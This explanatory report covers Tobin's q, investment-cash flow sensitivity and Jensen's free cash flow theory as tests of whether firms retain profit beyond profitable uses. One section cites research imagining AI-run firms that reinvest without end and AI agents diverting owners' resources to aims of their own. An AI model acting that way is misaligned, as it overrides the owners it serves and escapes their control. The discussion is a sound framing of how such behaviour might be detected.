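# Tobin's q and investment–cash flow sensitivity as tests for capital retained beyond profitable uses

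## What it means to retain capital beyond its profitable uses

Economists use Tobin's q and investment–cash flow sensitivity to judge whether a firm keeps more of its profit than it can invest well. Tobin's q is the ratio of a firm's market value to the cost of replacing its capital, which includes buildings, machines, inventories and other productive assets. Investment–cash flow sensitivity measures how closely a firm's investment follows the cash it earns.

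Keeping profit is normal and often wise. A growing company that paid out every dollar would have to borrow or sell new shares to build its next plant. Keeping profit becomes a concern when a firm has run out of worthwhile uses for the money.

### Profit, payout and the cost of capital

Profit is what remains of a firm's revenue after it has paid its workers, suppliers, lenders and taxes and has allowed for the wear on its capital. The firm can hand this money to its shareholders as dividends or share buybacks, which is payout, or keep it for its own use, which is retention. (The line for retained earnings on a balance sheet is a running total of everything the firm has kept over its life, much of which it may have spent on plant long ago. Retention here means the part of a single year's profit that stays in the firm.)

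The cost of capital is the return shareholders could expect from investing their money elsewhere at the same risk. It is the least a firm must earn on money it keeps. The firm is not billed for this cost and does not record it in its accounts.

A use of capital is profitable, as the term is used here, if its net present value is positive, meaning that its future returns are worth more today than it costs. Suppose the cost of capital is 10% and a project costs 100 and yields 6 a year forever. At 10%, a dollar due in one year is worth about 91 cents today, and a dollar due in two years about 83 cents. Discounted this way, the project's returns are worth 6/0.10, or 60, so its net present value is −40. The firm would still report a profit of 6 every year, which is one reason this kind of waste is easy to miss.

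*Capital Equipment Analysis* (Gordon and Shapiro, 1956) gives a rule for setting dividends. A firm that funds its best projects first earns a lower return on each additional project. The firm should cut its dividend and invest more while that return is above the rate shareholders require, and raise its dividend and invest less once the return falls below it. If shareholders require 10% and the firm can earn 15%, a dollar invested in the firm is worth more to them than a dollar paid out as a dividend.

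Suppose a firm has a profit of 60 and one good project, which costs 20 and returns 15% a year, while all its other options return 6%. It should keep 20 and pay out 40. If it keeps 50, it retains 30 beyond its profitable uses, and investing that 30 is overinvestment. The 40 it should have paid out is what Jensen (1986), in *Agency Cost of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, calls free cash flow. Jensen thought the conflict between managers and shareholders was especially severe when free cash flow is large.

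### The value of a firm that always keeps the same share

Retaining too much profit in a single year costs a firm little, but the losses add up if it does so every year. Suppose a firm without debt has capital K and earns a return r on all of it, old and new. Every year it reinvests a share b of its profit. Its cost of capital is k.

This year's profit is rK. The firm pays out (1 − b)rK and adds brK to its capital, so next year it starts with K(1 + br), and its profit and its payout are both larger by the same factor. Payout therefore grows at the rate br. The firm is worth the sum of all its future payouts at their present value:

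V = (1 − b)rK/(1 + k) + (1 − b)rK(1 + br)/(1 + k)² + …

Each term is the one before it times (1 + br)/(1 + k). As long as br is below k, the terms shrink and the series adds up to

**V = (1 − b) r K / (k − b r)**

If br reaches k, the terms stop shrinking and the sum has no finite value. Gordon and Shapiro derived the same relation between price, dividend and growth, but they took the share price as known and solved for k.

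With K = 1,000 and k = 10%, the formula gives these values. The last column is V divided by K, which is Tobin's q in this simple case.

| Return on capital (r) | Share retained (b) | First year's payout | Growth of payout | Value of the firm | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | none | 60 | 0% | 600 | 0.6 |
| 6% | half | 30 | 3% | 429 | 0.43 |
| 6% | all, forever | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | none | 100 | 0% | 1,000 | 1 |
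| 10% | half | 50 | 5% | 1,000 | 1 |
| 15% | none | 150 | 0% | 1,500 | 1.5 |
| 15% | half | 75 | 7.5% | 3,000 | 3 |

The 6% firm is worth 60/0.10 = 600 if it pays out all its earnings. If it always keeps half, its payout starts at 30 and grows by 3% a year, so its value drops to 30/0.07, or about 429. The dividend doesn't exceed 60 until year 25, and a dollar paid then is worth about nine cents today at a 10% discount rate.

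Each dollar that the firm invests at 6% is worth only 60 cents, so the firm loses 40 cents on it. The firm invests 30 in the first year and 3% more every year after, so its losses have a present value of 0.4 × 30/0.07, which is the missing 171. For the 15% firm, each dollar invested is worth 1.50, and keeping half its profit doubles its value from 1,500 to 3,000. At a return of exactly 10%, the share of profit that a firm keeps doesn't affect its value, so long as it pays out something.

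The derivative of a firm's value with respect to its retention rate b is rK(r − k)/(k − br)². Everything in that expression except r − k is positive, so its sign depends only on whether the return r is above or below the cost of capital k. Because retaining more lowers value only when returns fall short of the cost of capital, a high retention rate is not evidence against a firm without some information about its returns.

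Earnings growth is not evidence that a firm is retaining capital for profitable uses. A firm that earns a 6% return and keeps half its profit reports record earnings every year. *The Growth Illusion*, by Leibowitz and Kogelman, points out that a firm can raise its earnings substantially just by retaining more of them, without creating any extra value for shareholders. A firm with poor returns must also reinvest a larger share of its earnings to grow at a given rate. In Aswath Damodaran's *Excess Returns and Terminal Value*, Procter & Gamble, with a 15% return on equity, must reinvest a third of its earnings to grow by 5% a year. At a 6% return, the same growth would take five-sixths of its earnings.

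### What the formula assumes

The formula is consistent with Merton Miller and Franco Modigliani's theorem that dividends do not affect a firm's value, though the two seem to conflict. As Chicago Booth's *Why Merton Miller Remains Misunderstood* explains, the theorem holds the firm's real investments fixed and varies only the dividend, with the sale or repurchase of shares making up the difference. Suppose the 6% firm paid out its whole 60 but then sold new shares for 30 to fund the same poor projects. The old shareholders would have 60 in cash but would have given up a stake worth 30, leaving them no better off than before. The harm comes from the projects, and retention matters because it tends to decide whether they happen. Fischer Black's *Dividend Puzzle* gives the theorem's condition, which is that the dividend must not influence the corporation's business decisions. The theorem also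 leaves aside taxes, which can favour either payout or retention, and any information investors draw from a dividend about the firm's prospects.

The value of zero in the table holds only if shareholders are certain that no cash will ever reach them by any route. Many companies that have never paid a dividend trade at high prices because investors expect a later dividend, a buyback, or a buyer for the whole company. If the 6% firm keeps everything for fifty years and then closes and returns all its capital, it is worth about 157 today. Even a modest chance that someone will one day take control and pay out the cash gives the shares some value.

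The 3,000 at the other end is less reliable than it looks, because about half of it comes from dividends more than thirty years away, against about 14% for the 6% firm that keeps half. If the cost of capital were 11% instead of 10%, the 3,000 would fall to about 2,140, and if the firm kept 60% of its profit instead of half, it would rise to 6,000. Danielson and Heck, in *The perpetual growth model and the cost of computational efficiency*, warn that the formula can substantially overstate value because something may stop a firm's growth or put it out of business long before those dividends fall due. They consider the formula safer for firms that grow slowly and pay out a lot. No firm finds projects at 15% forever, so the 3,000 is best read as showing the direction of the effect rather than its size.

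### What an outsider can see

An outsider can read b from the accounts, but the other two quantities are harder to determine. Dividing a firm's profit by its market value can give a misleading estimate of the cost of capital. For the 6% firm that keeps half its profit, the result is 60/429, or 14%, and for its 15% counterpart it is 150/3,000, or 5%, when the true figure for both is 10%. Gordon and Shapiro saw the same distortion in real companies. U.S. Steel sold at half its book value in 1950, and its earnings yield grossly overstated the return that the market required. IBM, priced far above book, had an earnings yield of only two to three percent in 1955.

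The return on the next project is even harder to observe, because the accounts report the average return on all the firm's capital. For example, a firm might earn 15% on its existing capital of 1,000 but only 6% on anything new. This year it keeps 75 and invests it. The old business is worth 1,500 and the new investment 45, so the firm's market value is 1,545 on capital of 1,075. That ratio of 1.44 looks healthy, even though the new investment is worth 30 less than the firm spent on it.

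There are therefore two versions of q. Average q, the usual meaning of Tobin's q, is the market value of a firm divided by the cost of replacing its capital, which is 1.44 in this example. Marginal q is the value added by one more dollar of capital, here 0.6. In theory, investment should depend on marginal q, but nobody can observe it, so researchers use average q instead. The two are equal only under special conditions, one of which, that all capital earns the same return, does not hold in this example.

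Investment–cash flow sensitivity is the coefficient on cash flow in a regression of investment on q and cash flow. A coefficient of 0.2 would mean that, of two firms with the same q, the one with an extra dollar of cash flow invests about 20 cents more. Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen (1988) write in *Financing Constraints and Corporate Investment* that with perfect capital markets, a firm's investment decisions do not depend on its financial condition. The firm invests in whatever is worth doing and raises the money if it lacks it, so the coefficient should be zero. A positive coefficient may mean that managers spend cash because they have it. It may also mean that the firm faces a financing constraint, in which outside money costs it more than its own and good projects wait until cash comes in.

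### The question for AI-run firms

Some writers fear a future in which AI-run firms, where AI systems make the main decisions, reinvest without end and return nothing to people. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, imagines highly capable AI in barely regulated markets and argues that firms which pay profits to households would probably lose out to firms which do not, until little demand is left except the firms' own investment. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect AI to make more decisions about capital spending and describe growth that drifts away from human needs, though they allow that people might still benefit as owners of capital. In other work, humans still formally control the assets. *How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses AI-run corporations with human owners, and Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment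 and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models owners whose AI agents divert resources to aims of their own, with prices as a partial check. In the formula, the firm that Pueyo fears has b equal to one. This report calls it a self-expanding firm, meaning one that reinvests to grow whether or not growth pays its owners. From outside, it might look much like an ordinary company in an investment boom, or like a human firm whose managers enjoy running something large, and the question is whether q and the cash flow coefficient could distinguish the three.

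Someone testing a firm, or a group of firms, would go in this order:

1. Ask what reason the firm's managers could have to keep reinvesting at a loss to shareholders.
2. Measure q, and choose the level below which a firm counts as short of good projects.
3. See how the stock market values a dollar of cash that a low-q firm keeps.
4. Estimate how far investment follows cash flow once q is held fixed.
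5. Check whether that coefficient is an artefact of a badly measured q.
6. Separate overinvestment from a shortage of finance.
7. Find windfalls and shortfalls of cash that carry no news about the firm's opportunities, and see what happened to its investment.
8. Rule out an investment boom.
9. Work out what each of these results would look like for a self-expanding AI-run firm.

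## Why managers might keep reinvesting: Jensen's free cash flow theory

When the 6% firm keeps half its profit every year, its shareholders lose 171 of the 600 their firm could be worth. They would stop this if they could, but in a large company with thousands of shareholders, the managers decide. Michael Jensen, a finance professor, argued in 1986 that managers gain from keeping the money even when shareholders lose, and that they will keep it until something forces them to pay it out.

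### What managers gain from size

Managers of a larger firm control more people and money, and their pay tends to rise as sales grow. Middle managers also want growth, because many firms reward them with promotion instead of yearly bonuses, and a firm that stays the same size has few new posts to fill. Jensen drew these points from other people's research, including Gordon Donaldson's study of twelve large American companies, whose managers tried to maximise the cash and credit at their disposal rather than the value of the firm. The evidence on pay is weaker than the argument requires, because the link between pay and sales growth does not show that growth causes higher pay, as Jensen granted in *The Free Cash Flow Theory of Takeovers*, a longer 1987 paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston.

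Paying out profit reduces the resources managers control. It also exposes them to scrutiny, because a firm that has paid out its cash must ask lenders or new shareholders to fund its next project, and they may refuse or charge a high price. Managers who fund projects from the firm's own profits avoid both problems.

Jensen argued that competition is often weakest in the businesses that generate the most free cash flow. In a competitive market, a firm that wastes money has higher costs than its rivals and risks failing, but a broadcaster whose licence keeps out new rivals can waste money for years and still make a profit. The broadcaster may invest its surplus in projects that earn less than the cost of capital, or it may let its costs rise, which its accounts do not record as investment.

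Managers might keep free cash flow even if they care about their shareholders. In his 1987 paper, Jensen described the choice as a trade-off. Managers who hold shares or options care about the firm's value, which is highest when the firm keeps no free cash flow, but they also like having cash to spend as they choose. They therefore keep some, and Jensen called the resulting fall in value the agency cost of free cash flow.

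### How debt, takeovers and buyouts force the cash out

Managers can promise to pay out more by raising the dividend, but they can cut it later, and shareholders can do little about it. Borrowing to buy back shares is a stronger commitment because the firm must then pay interest every year, and lenders can take it to bankruptcy court if it does not.

Suppose the 6% firm borrows 300 at 10% and buys back shares with it. It now owes 30 a year in interest, so its managers decide only what happens to the other 30. If they still keep half, they put 15 into poor projects in the first year instead of 30. The remaining shares are worth 15/0.07, or 214, and the shareholders also have the 300 in cash, which makes 514 against the 429 they had before. Pledging half the profit to lenders has saved them half the loss. (The example leaves out taxes and assumes the firm never defaults.)

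Debt disciplines managers only if the firm pays the borrowed money out to shareholders. If it keeps the proceeds, its managers have more to waste. Heavy debt also raises the risk of bankruptcy and tempts shareholders to gamble with the lenders' money, so beyond some point more borrowing does harm. Jensen thought debt mattered less as a discipline for fast-growing firms with more good projects than cash, because they regularly have to raise money in the capital markets anyway.

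Jensen's broadest evidence is a collection of 32 average share-price reactions, gathered from other studies, to announcements of dividends, buybacks and changes in debt. Share prices rose by 14.0% on average when firms offered to swap debt for common stock and by 3.7% when firms started paying dividends. They fell by 3.6% when firms cut dividends. By his count, 29 of the 32 reactions fit the theory, while corporate taxes alone fail to explain 14 of them. But the averages mix firms that have free cash flow with firms that do not, as he acknowledged, and the theory's predictions do not hold for firms with more good projects than cash. Investors may also take a higher dividend as a sign that managers expect higher profits, which would raise the share price even at a firm that wastes nothing.

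Takeovers can remove the managers. Anyone who buys the 6% firm for less than 600 and then pays out all its profit makes money, so a bidder can offer up to 40% more than the market price of 429. Jensen reported that premiums in hostile bids had historically averaged more than 30% and had recently been about 50%. Only 40 of the 3,300 takeovers in 1986 were hostile, but he believed that many of the friendly ones happened because managers feared a hostile bid. A premium doesn't show where the gain comes from, though, and Andrei Shleifer and Lawrence Summers argued at the time that some of it came from breaking long-standing commitments to employees.

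Managers also spend free cash flow on buying other companies. In Jensen's example, the market expects firm A to waste its cash on projects with a net present value of −$100 million. Firm A instead uses the cash to buy firm B, and the merger brings no savings or new business. The two firms together are still worth $100 million more than before, because the cash has gone to B's shareholders and A's managers can no longer waste it. A merger that destroyed up to $100 million of value would still leave the two no worse off in total. Firm A's shareholders may see none of the gain, since managers who would otherwise have wasted the money have little reason to haggle over the price.

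In a leveraged buyout, a small group of investors buys all of a company's shares, mostly with borrowed money. In the buyouts Jensen surveyed, debt averaged more than five times equity. Top managers received over 30% of the shares on average, and the investors who organised the deal controlled the board. The typical candidate was a stable business with plenty of cash and little room to grow. Very few of these companies had gone bankrupt by 1987, but Jensen noted that a real test would need time and a recession.

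### The oil industry after 1973

Between 1973 and 1979 the price of crude oil rose tenfold. Oil companies' profits rose sharply because the reserves they already owned were worth far more, but finding new oil became less attractive. Americans used less oil, people stopped expecting large further price rises, and real interest rates and exploration costs went up. The average return on the industry's capital rose while the return on additional capital fell below the cost of capital, as with the earlier example of a firm earning 15% on its old business and 6% on anything new. Jensen concluded that the industry had to shrink while its profits were high.

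The oil industry had enough cash to keep spending heavily on exploration, and it did. The ten largest oil companies had a cash flow of $48.5 billion in 1984, 28% of the total for the top 200 American firms in a magazine's survey. Bernard Picchi, an analyst at the investment bank Salomon Brothers, studied 30 large oil firms and found that their exploration and development spending in 1982–84 earned less than 10% before tax. Each dollar spent produced future cash flows worth between less than 60 cents and slightly more than 90 cents, depending on the method and the year. Picchi advised 23 of the companies to cut this spending immediately by perhaps 25% to 30%.

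His ratio is close to marginal q, which outsiders can rarely estimate so directly. But it averages a year's projects, so the worst of them presumably returned less than that average.

Oil companies also spent outside their industry. Mobil bought the retailer Marcor, Exxon bought Reliance Electric and the office equipment maker Vydec, and Sohio, Arco and Amoco bought mining companies. Jensen ranked these among the least successful acquisitions of the decade. He attributed their poor results partly to managers' inexperience outside oil and partly to bad luck, as the minerals industry collapsed.

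Takeovers and the threat of them then changed what the companies did. The oil in the ground had become cheaper to buy through the stock market than to find by drilling, which Jensen explained by saying that share prices already allowed for the money that managers would waste. He compared four companies that restructured:

| Company | Share buyback | Other changes | Change in market value |
|---|---|---|---|
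| Phillips | 53% of shares | Higher dividend, lower capital spending | +20% |
| Unocal | 52% of shares | Lower costs and capital spending | +35% |
| Arco | 25% of shares | Higher dividend, exploration cut by 35–40% | +30% |
| Diamond-Shamrock | 6% of shares | Dividend cut by 43%, exploration raised by $100 million a year | −2% |

The pattern fits the theory well, though four companies are a small sample, and Phillips and Unocal were defending themselves against bidders. The evidence that managers wasted money is stronger than the evidence for why they did. Jensen himself described political pressure on the companies to reinvest their profits in exploration, and how hard it is for an organisation to drop practices that had worked for decades. Managers who wrongly expected oil prices to keep rising would also have drilled too much, even if they had no wish to run a large company.

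Griffin (1988), in *A Test of the Free Cash Flow Hypothesis*, tested the theory on the same industry, following 25 petroleum firms from 1979 to 1985. Their exploration spending mostly followed measures of profitability. Cash flow had an extra effect at the margin, but its size suggested that free cash flow could not fully explain what shareholders gained from restructuring. Baltagi and Griffin (1989), in *Alternative Models of Managerial Behavior*, compared the free cash flow theory with the rival explanation that some managers are worse than others. They examined exploration, bidding for leases and research separately, and found considerable support for the free cash flow theory. However, a firm that was short of finance would also explore more when cash came in, and its extra exploration would be profitable.

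### Which firms the theory describes

The theory applies to firms with large cash flows, few profitable projects and weak outside control. Managers who lack the cash have to persuade lenders or investors to fund their projects, and those with enough good projects can invest their cash profitably. Heavy debt or a credible threat of takeover forces managers to pay the cash out. Besides oil, Jensen named tobacco, forest products, food and broadcasting as industries that fit.

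For firms with free cash flow, share prices should rise on news of higher payouts and fall on news of higher capital spending. Their acquisitions outside their own industry should do worse than mergers within it, and they should attract takeover bids. John McConnell and Chris Muscarella found that between 1975 and 1981 oil companies' share prices fell when they announced more exploration, but in other industries share prices rose on news of more investment. Jensen admitted that the result outside oil was inconsistent with the theory and suggested that firms making such announcements tend not to have free cash flow. If he was right, only particular firms overinvest, and a test that averages across all firms will probably miss it.

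Krishna Palepu's comparison of 163 firms taken over in the 1970s with 256 that were not gives the theory more support. The firms taken over had grown more slowly and had less debt, although they held no more liquid assets than the others. *The Free Cash Flow Hypothesis for Sales Growth and Firm Performance* (2000) reports that firms with free cash flow gain less from sales growth than firms without it. Researchers have also used Tobin's q to identify firms that lack good projects, as Lang, Walkling and Stulz (1991) did for companies that bid for others in *A Test of the Free Cash Flow Hypothesis*.

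### Other motives, and what they predict

Managers may prefer an easy life to running a large firm. Such managers avoid hard decisions, such as closing old plants or opening new ones, so the firm changes too little and may not grow at all. They spend its surplus cash on whatever saves them trouble.

Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan found a setting in which the two motives look different. The American government auctions leases that let a company search an offshore tract for oil and gas, usually for five years, and public records show who bid, how much, and whether the tract proved productive. A preliminary draft, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Cash Flow and Investment Project Outcomes*, sets out the profit on a firm's leases as

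**Total profit = N × [p(R − C) − I − E]**

where N is the number of leases the firm buys, p is the chance that a tract is productive, R and C are the revenue and production cost if it is, I is the price of the lease, and E is the cost of exploring. Extra cash should change these in different ways, depending on why investment follows cash flow:

| Reason investment rises with cash flow | Leases bought | Productive tracts (N × p) | Total profit |
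|---|---|---|---|
| Cash flow signals better opportunities | More | More | Higher |
| Cash relieves a shortage of finance | More | More | Higher |
| Managers build empires | More | Uncertain | Lower |
| Managers want a quiet life | No more | No more | Lower |

In the final version of *Profitable Investments or Dissipated Cash?* (2005), firms with more cash spent more on leases but did not buy more of them, and the total number of productive tracts did not rise. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that managers were using the cash to simplify their jobs. A manager with money to spare can presumably bid high enough to be sure of winning without carefully working out what the tract is worth.

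Offshore leases made up only about 5% of capital spending by the firms in the 2003 draft, so the result may not hold for their other investments. It still shows a problem with interpreting the cash flow coefficient, which can be positive at a firm that is not expanding because overpaying for a lease counts as investment in the accounts.

Overconfident managers overestimate their projects. Giving an empire builder more shares should make him more careful, because he knowingly pursues projects that lose money for shareholders. More shares would not restrain an overconfident manager, who expects his projects to be profitable. He is also likely to think that the market undervalues the firm, and therefore to avoid issuing shares and to invest most when the firm has its own cash. Evidence on overconfident chief executives comes mainly from how they handle their own shares and options, and it is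 relevant to separating overinvestment from a shortage of finance.

Managers may instead reinvest because they aim to maximise earnings per share. *max EPS Payout Policy*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, shows that such a manager keeps cash whenever it can earn more than the firm's earnings yield, which is profit divided by market value. The 15% firm that keeps half its profit has an earnings yield of 5%, so its manager would accept a project returning 6% even though shareholders require 10%. The 6% firm that keeps half has a yield of 14%, so its manager would reject a good project returning 12%. This motive leads to overinvestment in firms with a high q, the opposite of what Jensen's theory predicts.

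Keeping cash can also serve shareholders. Stewart Myers and Nicholas Majluf argued in 1984 that managers often know more about their firm than investors do, so a firm that has to sell shares to fund a good project may get too little for them. A cash reserve avoids this problem. Jensen replied that this argument assumes managers act in shareholders' interests, and that managers often use the freedom a reserve gives them for other ends. *Corporate Payout Policy*, a 2009 survey of the research by DeAngelo, DeAngelo and Skinner, found both ideas useful. It combines the need to distribute free cash flow with investors' difficulty in valuing firms. This account explains the size and timing of payouts better than it explains the choice between dividends and buybacks.

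### How the theory stands now

When Jensen died in 2024, Wall Street's excesses led some obituarists to suggest that he had recanted. In *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen* (2025), René Stulz, a finance professor at Ohio State University who has worked on free cash flow, disputes this. He traces how Jensen widened the theory in 1993 to cover industries that new technology or foreign competition had left with too much capacity. Jensen calculated that General Motors' spending on research and capital equipment in the 1980s exceeded the rise in its value by $100 billion. This is not a clean measure of waste, because stronger rivals would have lowered the value of General Motors' existing business whatever it spent.

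Two of Jensen's later views limit where the theory applies. He came to believe that the collapse of the investment bank Drexel Burnham Lambert in 1990 and state laws against takeovers had weakened the takeover market, one of the main forces that made firms pay out cash. In 2005 he argued that managers of overvalued companies may destroy value to keep the share price up. Such a firm would have a high q, so a test that looks for overinvestment only among low-q firms would miss it.

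DeAngelo, Kahle and Skinner (2025), in *Agency cost of free cash flow, capital allocation, and payouts*, write that Jensen's theory transformed how economists think about payouts. They also point out that mature firms, which have more profit to hand out than new projects to fund, dominate the stock market by value and by earnings. Jensen's problem therefore concerns most of the market's value. An earlier paper by DeAngelo, DeAngelo and Stulz, *Dividend Policy, Agency Costs, and Earned Equity*, estimates that if the 25 largest long-standing dividend payers of 2002 had never paid dividends, they would have held $1.8 trillion in cash, or 51% of their assets, instead of $160 billion.

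Firms now pay out far more than they did when Jensen wrote. Kahle and Stulz (2020), in *Why Are Corporate Payouts So High in the 2000s?*, found that US public industrial firms paid out, on average, more than three times as much a year in dividends and buybacks in 2000–2019 as in 1971–1999, after inflation. Higher profits account for 37% of the increase, and a higher payout rate for the rest. Buybacks reached historic highs in the early 2020s, according to Asimakopoulos, Malley and Philippopoulos (2025).

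Much of this money is borrowed. Farre-Mensa, Michaely and Schmalz (2024) report in *Financing Payouts* that 43% of firms that make payouts also raise capital in the same year, and that outside money, mostly debt, funds 31% of all payouts. Many firms persistently pay out more than their free cash flow. This resembles Jensen's remedy of borrowing to pay shareholders, but *Financing Payouts* explains it as a way for profitable firms with moderate growth to manage their debt and cash together.

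Payouts look much smaller in Fried and Wang (2017), who put net payouts by public firms at about 22% of net income in 2005–2014, after excluding payouts funded by new borrowing. Their measure suits their question of whether payouts deprive public firms, as a group, of capital. It is less useful for Jensen's question, because money that young companies raise from investors does not stop an old company from wasting its profits.

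*Investor communication and payout policy*, in the Review of Finance, reports an experiment that gives some direct evidence that outside pressure still gets managers to pay out cash. Researchers sent companies randomly chosen short messages, each giving a different reason for paying dividends. Companies whose message mentioned investors' concern that managers might misuse spare cash were substantially more likely than the control group to raise their dividends. This shows that managers take the concern seriously, but a company that wasted no cash might also have raised its dividend to reassure investors.

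## Measuring Tobin's q and choosing the threshold

Jensen's theory applies to firms that have run short of good projects, and researchers testing it usually look for those firms with Tobin's q. In 1969 the economist James Tobin proposed that investment should depend on the market value of capital relative to the cost of producing it. A firm gains by buying a new machine if investors value it at $1.30 for every dollar it costs, but if they value it at 60 cents on the dollar, the firm would do better to pay the dollar out to shareholders.

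### From q to a rate of investment

A firm should invest when marginal q is above 1, but this rule doesn't specify how fast it should invest. If new capital cost the same however quickly a firm installed it, the firm would expand at once until marginal q fell to 1. Real firms expand gradually because building quickly adds expenses, called adjustment costs, from overtime, disrupted production and untrained staff.

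Suppose a firm normally invests a share a of its capital K each year, and that investing a different amount I costs it an extra (g/2)(I/K − a)²K, where g sets how steeply the cost rises. One more unit of investment then costs 1 for the unit itself plus g(I/K − a) for the disruption. The firm keeps investing until that total equals marginal q, which gives

**I/K = a + (q − 1)/g**

With a = 10% and g = 10, a firm with a q of 1 invests 10% of its capital a year, and a firm with a q of 1.5 invests 15%. A firm with a q of 0.6 still invests 6%, because cutting back abruptly is costly too. If its machines wear out at 10% a year, its capital shrinks by 4% a year. Some capital spending at a low-q firm is therefore justified, and this firm wastes only what it spends beyond 6%.

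Peters and Taylor (2016), in *Intangible capital and the investment-q relation*, estimated this equation for American public firms from 1975 to 2011. With the usual measures, the slope on q was 0.036, so a firm whose q rose from 1 to 2 would raise its yearly investment by only 3.6% of its capital. The slope corresponds to 1/g, which makes g about 28. Economists have long thought adjustment costs that high implausible. Counting intangible capital, such as research and brands, raised the slope to 0.070, which roughly halved the implied cost.

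The relation between investment and q may also be nonlinear. Song and Wee (2023), in *Bias-Corrected Nonlinear Investment-q Relation in the Cross Section of Firms*, studied manufacturing firms from 1983 to 2017 and found an S-shaped curve. Investment responds strongly to q in the middle of the range and very little at either end. Abel and Eberly suggested a reason in 1994. If a firm cannot resell its plant for what it paid, or bears a fixed cost each time it invests, small changes in q may not be worth acting on. *Bias Correction and Inference for Panel Quantile Regression* (2026) sorts firms by how much they invest instead of by q, and finds that a single average slope understates the response at high investment rates.

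If Song and Wee are right, the equation is a poor guide to how much a particular low-q firm should invest, because investment hardly varies with q when q is low. Using q to sort firms into groups makes more sense than using it to calculate how much each firm should invest.

### When average q can stand in for marginal q

The equation uses marginal q, but outsiders can calculate only average q. Fumio Hayashi showed in 1982 that the two are equal if the firm is too small to affect the prices at which it buys and sells, and if doubling its inputs doubles both its output and its adjustment costs. The firm's value is then proportional to its capital, so a new dollar of capital adds as much value as the average existing dollar.

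Few firms with spare cash meet these conditions. The firm that earned 15% on its old business and 6% on anything new had an average q of 1.44 and a marginal q of 0.6. The gap is wider when the old business is worth more. If a firm's existing assets cost 100 and are worth 300, and it spends 20 on a project worth 12, its marginal q is again 0.6 but its average q is 312/120, or 2.6.

If the firm kept investing in projects worth 60 cents per dollar spent, it would have to spend 500, five times its original capital, before average q fell to 1. It would then be worth 600 on capital of 600, and it would have wasted 200. In general, average q falls to 1 only when a firm has destroyed as much value as its old business was worth above cost.

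A firm with a low average q can still have profitable projects. Suppose a steelmaker's old mills cost 100 and are now worth 50, and it builds a modern plant for 20 that is worth 30. Its average q is 80/120, or 0.67, but its marginal q is 1.5. A test that treats every low-q firm as short of good projects would wrongly count the new plant as overinvestment.

One remedy is to divide the change in a firm's market value by what it invested, as Jensen did for General Motors. In the example of 20 spent on a project worth 12, this correctly gives 0.6 if nothing else changes. But if good news about the old business raises its value by 4%, the firm's total value rises by 24 instead of 12, and the estimate doubles to 1.2. Old assets are usually worth so much more than a year's investment that news about them affects the firm's value more than the investment does.

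Average q also depends on investors' expectations. The 6% firm's q dropped from 0.6 to 0.43 when it always kept half its profit, because shareholders expected the waste. A low q can therefore mean that a firm lacks good projects, that investors expect it to keep money anyway, or both.

### Calculating q from the accounts

For the numerator of q, most researchers add the market value of a firm's shares to its debt, usually measured at book value because most debt does not trade. Many then subtract current assets, such as cash and inventories, to leave the value of the firm's long-lived capital.

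The denominator of q should be the current cost of replacing the firm's capital, but a balance sheet records what the firm originally paid. Suppose a firm bought machines for 100 ten years ago, prices have risen by 3% a year, and machines in the same condition now cost 134. If the market values the firm's capital at 120, q is 1.2 using the book figure and 0.9 using replacement cost. Researchers often use the original cost before depreciation, which has the opposite effect when plant is worn out, because it overstates the firm's capital and makes its q too low.

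Steven Kaplan and Luigi Zingales, whose 1997 paper challenged the usual reading of the cash flow coefficient, used a simpler ratio. They divided the market value of all a firm's assets by their book value, which requires only a few figures from the accounts. This ratio includes cash in both the numerator and the denominator, so large cash holdings pull it towards 1. A firm with long-lived capital that cost 100 and is worth 60 has a q of 0.6, but if it also holds 300 in current assets, the simpler ratio is 360/400, or 0.9. The firms most likely to hold free cash flow are therefore among those for which the ratio is least accurate.

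A larger problem with both the shortcut and the standard measure is that they leave out most intangible capital. American accounting rules treat spending on research, advertising and staff training as an expense in the year it happens, so what a firm builds this way almost never appears among its assets. Peters and Taylor found that the median firm had bought only 3% of its intangible capital from others, so nearly all of the rest was missing from its balance sheet.

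Their remedy is total q, which adds an estimate of intangible capital to the denominator. They estimate research capital by taking last year's stock, subtracting a share for obsolescence and adding the new spending. They do the same with 30% of selling, general and administrative expenses, assuming that this part builds the firm's organisation, brands and customer relationships, while the other 70% covers that year's running costs. They take the value of purchased intangible assets from the balance sheet.

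Consider a firm with shares worth 320, debt of 60, current assets of 80 and physical capital of 100. It has spent 21 a year on research for decades. If research loses 15% of its value each year, the firm's research capital settles at 21/0.15, or 140. The firm also spends 40 a year on selling and administration, of which 12 counts as investment. At the 20% annual rate of decay that Peters and Taylor use for this spending, the capital it creates settles at 12/0.20, or 60. Together, the two stocks give the firm intangible capital of 200.

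| Measure | Market value | Capital | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard q | 320 + 60 − 80 = 300 | 100 | 3.0 |
| Market-to-book shortcut | 320 + 60 = 380 | 80 + 100 = 180 | 2.1 |
| Total q | 320 + 60 − 80 = 300 | 100 + 200 = 300 | 1.0 |

Standard q suggests that this firm has excellent prospects, while total q suggests that it only just earns its cost of capital. Differences this large occur in practice. In 2013, Google's standard q was 10.1 and its total q was 3.2. Intangibles made up 43% of capital on average across the study's firms. Researchers who discard any q above 10 as unrealistic would lose 7% of observations using standard q but only 1% using total q.

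Peters and Taylor judged each measure by how well it explains investment. Total q did better than the standard measure for every type of investment they tried, though sometimes only slightly, and the market-to-book shortcut did worst. They also estimated how closely each measure tracks true q, which no one can observe. Total q accounted for about 60% of the variation and the standard measure for 49%. The 40% or so that total q leaves unexplained also affects the cash flow coefficient.

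### Putting a price on intangible capital

The total q of 1.0 depends heavily on the assumed depreciation rates. The 15% rate for research is a default, and Peters and Taylor use industry rates from 10% for drug makers to 40% for computer equipment. The same accounts give a research stock of 210 and a total q of 0.81 at the drug makers' rate, and a research stock of 52.5 and a total q of 1.41 at the computer makers' rate. For most firms, the share of administrative spending that counts as investment matters at least as much, because organisation capital makes up about three-quarters of the average firm's intangibles. The 30% share is a convention borrowed from earlier work.

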